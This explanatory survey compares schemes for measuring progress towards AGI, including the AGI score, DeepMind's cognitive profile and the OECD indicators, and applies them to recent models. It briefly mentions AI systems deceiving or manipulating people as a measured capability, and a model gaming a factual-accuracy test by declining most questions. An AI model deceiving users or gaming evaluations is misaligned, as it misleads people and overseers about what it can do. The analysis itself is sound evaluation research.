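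The larger departure from CHC is at the top of the hierarchy, where the AGI score has a sum instead of a general factor. Hendrycks and colleagues don't estimate a general factor for AI, and they couldn't have done so with only two graded models, because factor analysis needs scores from many test-takers. In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict performance on other mental tasks well, which would be a reason to give them extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this relationship may not hold for AI, and they weight all ten abilities equally because they don't know which matter most. They treat a high score on Raven's puzzles as evidence of abstract reasoning and adaptability to new problems, not of overall intelligence.

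Intelligence tests for people usually compare a person with others of the same age, so an average adult gets an average score by definition. The AGI score instead measures performance on a fixed set of tasks, and 100% means passing all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100% describes a "highly proficient" person and that a college degree wouldn't be enough. A graduate might well fail the competition algebra or miss the top tenth on Raven's puzzles. Few people could see a list of up to 20 words and recall at least 90% of them two days later, and the tasks also include generating short videos, which people can do only with tools. The paper reports no scores for actual people. Such scores would help readers interpret a result of 57%, which would look different if typical graduates scored 70% than if they scored 95%.

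The percentage is therefore a total of points, not a percentile, the share of human thinking that a model can do, or a measure of how much work remains. A point for fast arithmetic, which both models earned, counts the same as a point for remembering a film two days later, which neither earned. Khoja and Hiscott's description of GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI" is true only of its point total.

### The case for the score and its admitted limits

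Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a precise definition of general intelligence gives people a fixed target to debate. It can also reveal gaps that ordinary benchmarks miss. A model may do well on a complex task by using a strong ability to compensate for a weak one, which the researchers call a "capability contortion". Testing simpler abilities separately makes such compensation harder. GPT-5 did very well at mathematics but failed tasks that most adults find easy, such as judging rhythm. Developers learn more about what to fix from those failures than from another high score in mathematics.

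Separate tests can't isolate the abilities completely. Understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory, and recognising an object in a photograph takes knowledge as well as sight. One weakness can therefore lower scores under several headings. GPT-5's trouble with images probably also lowered its scores for reasoning, working memory and speed, so better vision might raise its total by more than the six points it lost in visual processing.

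The paper acknowledges other limits. Its examples are in English, and its questions about culture lean towards the United States. Its knowledge tests cover only some subjects, and its list of abilities isn't exhaustive. Equal weighting is one of many reasonable choices, and other weights would change the result. If reasoning and mathematics counted for 20 points each and the other eight abilities for 7.5 each, GPT-5 would get 64% for the same performance, and GPT-4 would get 25%.

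They also warn that the total "could be misleading". A system that scored 90% overall but 0% for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited its usefulness, so they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. This is sound advice, though the single percentage is much easier to repeat. They might have avoided the problem with a formula that penalised very low scores, but they kept the simple sum for convenience.

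### Khoja's forecast

A scale with a fixed endpoint also lets people make forecasts that others can check. Adam Khoja of CAIS, a co-author of the scoring paper, estimates a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In October 2025, the paper said only that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

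Khoja and Hiscott reach this view by looking at the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points and asking what kind of advance each would need. They distinguish ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and paradigm shifts such as the introduction of pretrained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They conclude that ordinary engineering can probably close every gap except long-term memory storage, which needs a standard breakthrough. The forecast depends on that breakthrough because a model with no points for storage can't score more than 90%, and passing 95% would require more than half of the storage points.

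Khoja and Hiscott's evidence for the other gaps varies in strength. For visual reasoning, they cite part of SPACE, one of the five benchmarks with an 80% pass mark. GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8% on it and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people average 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of where things are in a scene, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. These are large gains in a little over a year, so it was reasonable to expect more. For intuitive physics, they cite IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. The best models did only slightly better than chance, and Khoja and Hiscott had no similar trend to support their expectation that general progress would help there too.

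They were responding partly to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had said AGI was about a decade away. They grant that Karpathy may mean something else by "AGI", so a model could score above 95% in 2028 without proving him wrong.

Khoja later repeated the forecast in an undated note on a second copy of his essay with Hiscott. He wrote that the latest models had made him "more confident" in the forecast, but he kept the same probabilities and didn't name the models. The note adds little evidence because he doesn't say which lost points those models would recover.

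### Progress since GPT-5

In August 2026, the project page for Hendrycks and colleagues' framework still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* reuses those two profiles and compares newer models on other benchmarks. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced a dashboard that tracks progress towards AGI and ranks newer models on text, vision and risk. The rankings use average benchmark scores, which a reader can't convert into points for the ten abilities.

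Models have improved overall. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into a capability index that puts GPT-5 at 150 and Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, at about 162.5. But the index doesn't show whether the improvement came in the areas where GPT-5 lost points. Besides the points it lost in long-term memory storage, GPT-5 lost seven in speed, six each in working memory, retrieval and visual processing, four in auditory processing, three in reasoning and one in general knowledge.

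The evidence from 2026 is most encouraging for reasoning. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that collects benchmark results, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a model infers a rule from a few examples. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the ARC-AGI tests related to their induction task, and Khoja and Hiscott reported in 2025 that models were still below human level on them. The two missing induction points are therefore among those that newer models are most likely to have gained. A grader would still have to confirm this with Raven's puzzles in picture form, because Khoja and Hiscott suspected that models had more trouble seeing the puzzles than reasoning about them.

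Results for vision are mixed. *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, published in 2026 by Snap, the company behind Snapchat, tested 16 models on 80 questions. GPT-5.5 scored 93.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88.8%, and nine models made no mistakes on questions about how objects are positioned and connected. That suggests that spatial logic is no longer a serious obstacle, but Snap's test isn't one of the five that a model must pass for the two visual reasoning points. Results are less favourable on MindCube, which the scheme does use. People score about 95% on a subset of its questions, and Epoch AI reports that leading models "remain far lower". The pass mark is 90%, so these models would probably still miss the point for spatial navigation. Neither test covers the tasks that determine the missing points for perception, video generation or complicated images, and visual scanning.

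There is less reason to assume that models have regained the four points for avoiding made-up answers. To earn them, a model must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without searching the web. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30%. Khoja and Hiscott noted that Anthropic's Claude models did much better, though still not as well as people. The Aggregate Digest lists a score of 26.17 for Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, on AA-Omniscience, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, with a maximum of 100. This was the second-best of 367 entries, so even leading models were far from reliable on hard factual questions. But the score can't be converted into a SimpleQA error rate. A model might also meet the 5% limit by declining to answer most questions, and a grader would have to decide whether that deserves full marks.

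The case for recovery on audio still rests on arguments from October 2025. Khoja and Hiscott thought large AI companies hadn't made sound a priority, and pointed out that the start-up Sesame AI had much better voice models than those companies did. Better voices would help with only one of the four points GPT-5 lost, since the other three were for hearing speech sounds, keeping a beat and judging music. Companies may have made progress on these too, but good speech recognition or a natural voice wouldn't prove it.

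Speed is the hardest to judge from published results, because benchmarks rarely time a model against a person on simple tasks. GPT-5 was already faster than people at reading, writing and arithmetic. It lost its seven points on tasks such as finding a shape in a picture, reacting to a signal and moving a pointer. Speed is usually measured by how much text a model produces per second, which is a poor guide to its speed on those tasks. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, part of an annual review of AI, shows models ahead of people on several benchmarks by 2025 but still behind at operating a computer. That comparison measures success rather than speed, but a model that struggles to use a computer is unlikely to close a row of browser tabs as quickly as an adult with a mouse.

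## A profile against human scores, with no total

Hendrycks and colleagues add up ten scores and advise readers to look at the individual scores as well as the total. In a scheme that Google DeepMind published in March 2026, Burnell and colleagues would rank a system against a sample of people on each of ten cognitive faculties and report the ten positions side by side as a cognitive profile, without a total. They think earlier measures cover too little of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with people. Their plan is stricter on both counts, but it needs a large programme of testing that has barely begun.

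### The ten faculties

Eight faculties are basic. Problem solving and social cognition are composites, because each uses several of the others at once. The matches with the AGI score in the last column are approximate.

| Faculty | What it covers | Nearest part of the AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text, from detecting edges to following a video | Visual and auditory processing; reading |
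| Generation | Producing text, speech, code and actions such as mouse movements | Writing; voice |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters to a goal, while still noticing unexpected changes | No separate item |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from instruction, practice, rewards or watching others | Long-term memory storage |
| Memory | Keeping facts, events and skills over time, and dropping outdated ones | General knowledge; long-term memory storage and retrieval |
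| Reasoning | Deduction, induction, analogy, finding the best explanation, calculation | On-the-spot reasoning; part of mathematics |
| Metacognition | Knowing one's limits, judging one's confidence, catching one's errors | Avoiding made-up answers, in part |
| Executive functions | Setting goals, planning, suppressing habits, switching tasks, working memory | Working memory; planning; adaptation |
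| Problem solving | Combining other faculties to solve new problems, from everyday physics to scientific questions | On-the-spot reasoning; part of mathematics |
| Social cognition | Reading social cues, working out what others believe, cooperating, negotiating, persuading | Theory of mind |

The AGI score gives 30 of its 100 points to general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which are roughly school subjects. Burnell and colleagues spread the same material over several faculties. They put history and science under memory and reading under perception, and they split mathematics between reasoning and problem solving. GPT-5 gained six points over GPT-4 in mathematics, a fifth of its total improvement, and that gain would be much less visible in their profile.

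Metacognition, attention and social cognition, by contrast, each count as a full faculty. On Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, a model that can't tell when it is wrong, or that misreads people, would lose only a few points. They give ten points to speed, which isn't one of the faculties, and three to making images and video. Burnell and colleagues say people can't generate images directly, and leave such abilities to later versions of their list.

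Burnell and colleagues define the faculties by what a system accomplishes, whatever its inner workings. For memory, they ask how much a system can remember, for how long and how accurately. They avoid the usual division into short-term and long-term memory because it describes human brains. Language models receive text directly, without seeing letters on a page. People have no equivalent ability, so they require an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

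They don't quite keep to this principle. Their definition of reasoning excludes "automatic pattern matching", but a tester who sees only a system's answer can't always tell whether the system reached it by reasoning or by pattern matching. Their definition of generation includes producing internal thoughts, which they admit may be impossible to evaluate.

### From tasks to percentiles

The protocol starts with a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that they can't have appeared in a model's training data, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people and hard for AI, and others should test the limits of human ability. Testers should also mix multiple-choice with open questions, and single answers with longer exchanges, because details of the format can raise or lower scores for both people and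 AI.

A large, representative sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions to provide the human baseline. Burnell and colleagues include only adults who finished upper secondary school, because they want to know how systems will cope with real situations, which require knowledge that people usually develop through schooling and by adulthood. This standard is lower than the one in DeepMind's levels, which compare systems with skilled adults, but it still puts "the human median" somewhat above the median of all adults.

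Finally, testers work out the system's percentile on each faculty, which requires a single score per faculty for every person and system. They could average the task scores, but Burnell and colleagues think item response theory might work better. This family of statistical models estimates ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, taking into account how hard each question is.

Even without an overall total, each of the profile's ten faculty scores combines several abilities. Perception covers both sight and hearing, so a system with excellent hearing and poor sight might appear average. Burnell and colleagues break each faculty down into narrower abilities, and testers could publish those scores too, though the profile would be much longer than ten numbers.

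Each position also needs a margin of error. Prompts may be badly written, tasks may be too similar, a test may not isolate the faculty it is meant to measure, and a model may give very different answers to the same task. With enough noise, a system at the 55th percentile for attention may be no better than one at the 48th.

### Three imaginary systems

The paper illustrates the method with three hypothetical profiles. One system is below the human median on at least one faculty. Burnell and colleagues would conclude that it has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. Another is above the median on all ten and should do well in many situations. The last is at the 99th percentile on all ten, so it can match almost anyone in the sample at anything the tests cover. Even then they would want more scrutiny, because no practical sample includes the full range of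 human ability. (The caption to their chart has this system beating everyone in the sample. They explain elsewhere that this would be a somewhat stronger test, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to measure.)

Few people are above the median on all ten faculties. If scores on the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. People who score well on one mental test do tend to score well on others, but even if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, and scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be about one in eleven. More than nine people in ten would then share the first system's profile, with its "significant cognitive weaknesses". Burnell and colleagues write that the second system can match at least 50% of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people could match such a system on all ten.

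Their claim about real situations is also still a hypothesis. It is plausible that a system that can't plan will fail at long tasks, and that one with poor social understanding will handle people badly. But they acknowledge that researchers have yet to show how strongly each faculty affects practical work. So they want developers to test a system on the actual job before deploying it, and to use the profile to explain its failures.

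### Speed, creativity and propensity

Burnell and colleagues leave three characteristics out of the ten faculties, for different reasons. One is speed, which depends partly on thinking, since a good strategy saves time, but also on hardware and network connections. They would still measure it across all the faculties, because a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, and a self-driving car must spot a hazard in time to avoid it.

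Creativity is hard to measure objectively. A common definition requires a product to be new and good, but people disagree about whether a product is good, especially when nothing like it existed before. The profile covers some of what creativity requires, such as knowledge, problem solving and the ability to produce many distinct ideas.

Propensity is what a system tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. It differs most clearly from ability in social cognition, which includes deception. A system that can mislead people skilfully would score higher on that faculty, even if it never lies to its users. Burnell and colleagues note that deception and persuasion could count as harmful capabilities, so a higher position in the profile isn't always better. They consider propensities critical to deployment decisions but beyond the scope of their paper.

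### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, had already released a scheme without a total, its AI Capability Indicators, on 3 June 2025. More than 50 experts worked on the indicators over five years. They grade AI from 1 to 5 on each of nine scales. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means reproducing every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these ratings for November 2024.

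| Scale | Level | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models have wide knowledge and work in many languages, but make things up and reason unreliably |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models remember earlier exchanges well but perceive little of a social situation |
| Problem solving | 2 | Specialised programs excel at jobs such as planning logistics; language models are too brittle |
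| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero found surprising strategies in board games; language models are typically at level 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models adjust their approach but struggle to evaluate their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models apply stored knowledge to new cases but don't learn in real time |
| Vision | 3 | Systems cope with modest changes in lighting and appearance |
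| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms work well in controlled settings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery and factory robots handle short, well-defined tasks |

These ratings describe the best AI in each field, so no single system has this profile. The 3 for creativity comes from AlphaZero, which can't hold a conversation. Even systems at the same level can have little in common. GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO are both at level 2 for social interaction, GPT-4o for its memory and AIBO partly for its body and basic identity.

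A 3 on one scale also doesn't mean the same as a 3 on another. The experts arranged each scale with past achievements at the bottom and unsolved problems at the top, which is largely why every rating is a 2 or a 3. They disagreed about how hard some problems are. The knowledge scale puts solving the problem of made-up answers at level 5, while the metacognition scale puts the ability to evaluate knowledge critically at level 3. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. It also states that AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that level, whereas the overview requires only most of them.

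The OECD could rate every scale because it used expert judgement where good tests were missing, as they were for creativity and social interaction. Burnell and colleagues ask for much better evidence but give no ratings. The OECD eventually wants proper tests too, which its article *From PISA to AI* calls "a PISA for AI", and it plans to start developing some in 2027.

The ratings are two years old. The experts considered an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but left o3 and DeepSeek's R1 for the next edition, which they planned for early 2026. Some of their reasons for the ratings are also outdated. For example, they thought language models couldn't produce anything substantially different from existing human knowledge, which is hard to maintain now that AI has written new mathematical proofs.

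The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. That would require a robot as dexterous as a person, although the OECD describes AGI as matching people's cognitive and social abilities.

### Tests since March 2026

Burnell and colleagues found too few good tests for five of their ten faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. DeepMind therefore ran a contest with Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those five.

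The winners of one prize for executive functions built Turn Bench, a set of simple games. In one, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes partway through. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, one of the two developers, describes a game in which Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time. The model wrote that this had been a critical mistake and then kept building. That looks like a failure to switch plans, which the test is meant to detect.

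Turn Bench is a good idea but is still far from the full protocol. Only five people tried the games, and although they found them easy, that is too few to calculate a percentile. zxsimon also acknowledges that a model might do better with a different prompt, and that nobody has shown that success in these games carries over to real work.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) covers all five of the contest's faculties, with 452 questions in its main tasks and a sixth task that came out of the contest. Every question also tests how well the model monitors its own performance, so the battery is mainly a study of metacognition in different settings. *CogGym* (2026) proposes testing models on existing cognitive science experiments. This would supply many tasks, but the aim is to measure how closely machines simulate human thought. A model that never made a typical human mistake might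 rank above most people but simulate them poorly. Published experiments also don't meet Burnell and colleagues' requirement that tasks be private.

### A partial profile of real systems

Nobody appears to have published a full ten-faculty profile of a real system. The closest work is *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard intelligence test, for six models from 2023 and 2024. Isaac Galatzer-Levy also co-wrote the DeepMind paper. Clinical psychologists marked the models' answers. The table gives the percentage of people that each of three models outperformed.

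| | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Working memory | over 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Perceptual reasoning | 0.3 | under 0.1 | 10 |

These results make a good case against totals. On the test's scale, where the human average is 100, GPT-4o scored 141, 150 and 58. A simple average of about 116 would make it look like a fairly bright person and misrepresent all three abilities. But a short profile can also hide large differences within a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 10th percentile for perceptual reasoning combines an average result on puzzles about balancing weights with almost the lowest possible result on finding what is missing from a picture.

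Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote 428 harder questions to follow newer models, because the models had reached the top of the human scale on some tests and the bottom on others. They emphasise that models learned to solve algebra puzzles much faster in words than in pictures, but in their data the gap had closed by the latest model. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 46% of the puzzles in words and 31% in pictures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% of both. Scores for finding missing parts of pictures rose more slowly, from 53% to 80%. These gains weaken their suggestion that current designs have a fundamental limit in vision. No people took the new tests, so these scores cannot go into the kind of profile that Burnell and colleagues want.

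### Whether readers will add it up anyway

One objection to a profile is that readers want to know which of two systems is further ahead. If they see ten percentiles for each system and no official formula for combining them, many will average them or remember only the most striking one. A published total at least has a method that others can criticise.

The OECD has already added up its own profile in its AI Capability Gap index, which compares AI's levels on the nine scales with what each occupation requires. A small gap means that AI is close to being able to do the work. The OECD intends the index as a guide to the next five to ten years, and warns that the real effects will depend on adoption, regulation and social choices. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) reports that the index covers about 900 occupations, and describes the risk of displacement for many clerical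 workers as "now".

A total makes sense once it has a purpose. Suppose one job requires level 4 in language and level 3 in knowledge, while another requires level 4 in both social interaction and manipulation. On the OECD's ratings, AI falls short of the first job by one level and of the second by a total of four. The job determines which scores count, but "general intelligence" has no such list of requirements. Until researchers know how much each faculty contributes to real performance, any weights in an overall total will be guesses. A profile lets readers choose weights that suit their own question.

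This is a good reason not to publish an average, but Burnell and colleagues still summarize results in their example profiles, which group systems by their lowest score. A system at the 95th percentile on nine faculties and the 40th on attention would be in the same group as one at the 10th percentile on everything, and readers who want a single verdict may well use that grouping.

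## What the schemes say about the same AI system

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on social media that AGI had arrived. Both gave a single overall verdict rather than a cognitive profile, and neither named a definition or a test. Anyone can still apply the schemes to Astra, but different schemes give different answers from the same published results.

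### The claims and the first replies

When a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission or a spiritual idea, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). Huang had already made his claim in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI could already build a technology company worth $1 billion. Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) credits Huang with that definition of AGI, but an earlier report in Fortune (2026) shows that Fridman proposed it. Huang accepted it with the reservation that the company needn't stay that valuable, and he didn't mention it in September.

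OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang could be right even with such an incentive, but he gave readers no way to check his claim. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) thought the model looked impressive but expected it to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also noted that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had got an advance look at it.

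Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said Astra hadn't achieved AGI because no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by. Her reason supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can show whether Astra has achieved AGI.

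Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had already called the chatbots of 2023 AGI, told Musser that predicting the next word takes so much knowledge of the world that a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Astra meets that definition of AGI, but it was not the first model to do so.

### The published results

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) is a more systematic response, comparing Astra's public results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. The only evidence for Turing's conversation test and the Lovelace test, in which a machine must make something its designers can't account for, came from earlier GPT models. Astra had results on many recent benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, on which it scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around the model. The AGI Society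 also lists tests that require a robot, such as making coffee in a stranger's home, and notes that Astra had no direct results for some proposed components of general intelligence.

The results it did find were uneven. The table adds scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | Fable 5.1 (%) |
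|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6 | 65.7 | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | Operating a computer | 59.3 | 53.6 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 57.9 | 37.3 | 55.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Hard academic questions | 57.2 | – | 65.0 |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4 | 18.1 | 31.4 |

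The gap between 97.6% and 41.4% is hard to interpret because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and OpenAI lists no human scores beside them. A skilled office worker might score 30% or 95% on AutomationBench. Comparisons between models are safer. Fable 5.1 did better than Astra on Humanity's Last Exam and on a broad index of results, where it scored 65.7 to Astra's 61.2, so anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its overall results would have to consider Fable 5.1 too.

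OpenAI also announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the two claims. The AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model found the proof and that Astra only formalised and checked it. A company may have AGI-like abilities spread across several systems without any one of them being AGI.

Its comparison includes ten tasks that Marcus drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They regard success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" concrete, but it includes both laughing at the right moments in a film, which almost anyone can do, and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could.

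### An estimated level

These grades are estimates from public results, not ratings by the schemes' designers. On DeepMind's grid, Astra is probably Expert or better at some narrow tasks. For example, it helped to show that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

To count as Competent AGI, Astra has to match the median skilled adult on most tasks. If "most" means just over half, a tester who chose mainly academic and computer-based tasks could plausibly award that level. If it means nine tasks in ten, Emerging AGI is the safer estimate, largely because Astra is less reliable on long tasks. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. A professional who failed half of their day-long assignments would probably rank below the median in their profession.

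The "competent AGI" in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* works within a specific domain under close supervision. DeepMind's grid would class such a system as narrow, so Forrester only appears to agree with the higher grade. Astra doesn't fit clearly into any one of OpenAI's five stages. The prime-number result is work for an Innovator, the fourth stage, but the 41.4% score on AutomationBench suggests that Astra is still an unreliable Agent, the third.

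### A partial AGI score

OpenAI's launch results include few of the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues specify for their AGI score, so the table starts from GPT-5's points and adds reasonable inferences about Astra.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-5 | Evidence from Astra's results |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 | 96% on hard science questions, but the missing point is for culture |
| Reading and writing | 10 | No points left to gain |
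| Mathematics | 10 | No points left to gain |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | Very high ARC-AGI scores; probably gains the missing 3 |
| Working memory | 4 | Nearly perfect on long texts, but the missing points are for images, sound and links between senses |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | No test across separate sessions |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | No test of factual recall without a web search |
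| Visual processing | 4 | Much better at reading screens and sheet music; none of the scheme's own tests |
| Auditory processing | 6 | No audio tests |
| Speed | 3 | Faster computer use; no timing against people |

GPT-5 probably lost its three reasoning points on picture puzzles and card sorting. Astra scored 95% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and the ARC-AGI-3 games, like card sorting, require players to work out unstated rules. If Astra gained those three points and kept everything GPT-5 had, it would score 60%. That is probably too low, because Astra may also have gained some of the other 30 points that GPT-5 missed outside long-term memory storage. OpenAI has given Astra a way to keep notes and search its earlier work in long coding sessions, but a grader would have to decide whether notes held in outside software count as the model's memory.

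A grader could easily be misled by Astra's 4.2% score on OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark. The AGI score awards a model four points for avoiding made-up answers if its error rate is below 5%, but it requires a test on factual questions, and OpenAI appears to be counting false claims about the model's own abilities.

### A human baseline for one kind of game

Burnell and colleagues' profile would need ten percentiles, and the public evidence provides none of them. The closest match to their human baseline comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had tested the benchmark's games on about 500 members of the public without selecting them for puzzle skill. In its higher-scoring setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

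Beating the median on nearly every level doesn't put Astra at the 96th percentile, because it could be only slightly better than average each time. The median also leaves out people who never finished the level, so Astra is compared only with players who did. To work out a percentile, testers would need the full spread of scores from a representative sample.

They would also need tests of other faculties. The games draw on learning, reasoning and planning, but they have fixed rules and definite goals and reveal little about attention or social understanding. ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The OECD's ratings wouldn't replace the missing tests, because they don't describe any single model.

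### Grading the definitions

Three months before Astra's release, Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposed a way to grade definitions of AGI instead of AI systems. The purpose is to find out which definitions could support a public ruling. Each definition gets a low, partial or high rating on five criteria:

- whether competent evaluators could turn it into a test and agree on the result;
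- whether it requires breadth, in areas chosen before anyone sees a system's scores;
- whether it makes clear if a system must act autonomously;
- whether it specifies the standard, such as which people to compare with;
- whether results stay comparable when the rules change.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from a verdict, who certifies it, who can challenge it and who can revise the rules. The ratings have no total score, because a single number would hide the disagreements they are meant to show.

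| AGI defined by | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic value (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human psychology (the AGI score) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
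| Learning efficiency (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The psychological definition does well because it builds on standard human tests, fixes its ten abilities in advance and uses the well-educated adult as its standard. It is only partly clear on autonomy because it doesn't specify whether answering prompts is enough. It is only partly stable because its designers can still change the weights and the way they adapt human tests.

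Two of the "high" ratings for testability look generous. Hendrycks and colleagues leave the scoring of many tasks to a grader's judgement. ARC Prize has precise tests, but it announced in advance that even a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove AGI. That makes its definition less testable, because a system could pass the test without settling whether it is AGI.

Aguilera Briones then examines a common argument, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The argument can hold if AGI means better performance on a chosen set of tasks. It fails under the psychological definition, which requires a system to match the adult on every ability, and under the learning-efficiency definition. The systems rank as Emerging on DeepMind's levels, and the question can't be settled under OpenAI's charter without evidence that AI can replace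 workers broadly. The phrase "well-educated adult" makes the argument sound as if it meets the psychological definition, although it meets only the much easier task-based one.

This analysis used evidence from 2024 and 2025, some of which is out of date. The learning-efficiency verdict relied on a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, far below the 95% that OpenAI reports for Astra. The psychological verdict is less dated, because nobody has published a test showing that Astra can store long-term memories. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions, rated them and wrote the sample argument, and acknowledges that independent raters might disagree. But the central result doesn't depend on the exact ratings, because two people can accept the same scores and still reach opposite verdicts.

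People who use different definitions of AGI could keep disagreeing about Astra however capable it became, so the size of the dispute doesn't prove that AGI hasn't arrived, contrary to an argument in Huxiu.

### Whether to use the word at all

Some researchers reject AGI as a goal or as something to measure. In the strongest version of their case that Aguilera Briones describes, calling an ability part of general intelligence involves a judgement about which abilities and futures are worth pursuing, and more test results can't settle that judgement. Johnson, for example, argues that OpenAI's charter ranks productivity above care, ethical judgement and democratic reasoning because it counts only economically valuable work. A laboratory that took such a definition as its target would have reason to neglect whatever the definition left out.

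Another, more practical objection is that much useful work doesn't need the term AGI, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called an "irrelevant marketing term". Safety researchers can study deception, human oversight or dangerous abilities without deciding whether any system is AGI. Economists can study growth directly. Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia told Roytburg that if investors expected AI to raise growth by one percentage point, interest rates after inflation should rise by roughly as much, and that Astra's release had added little. This approach measures investors' expectations rather than the model's abilities, but it avoids the argument over definitions.

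The usual reply is that decisions already depend on the word "AGI", so refusing to define it lets whoever benefits choose the definition. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was the clearest example. Public reports indicate that the original 2019 terms let OpenAI decide when it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and that an independent panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. Aguilera Briones notes that the companies don't explain why in the public documents.

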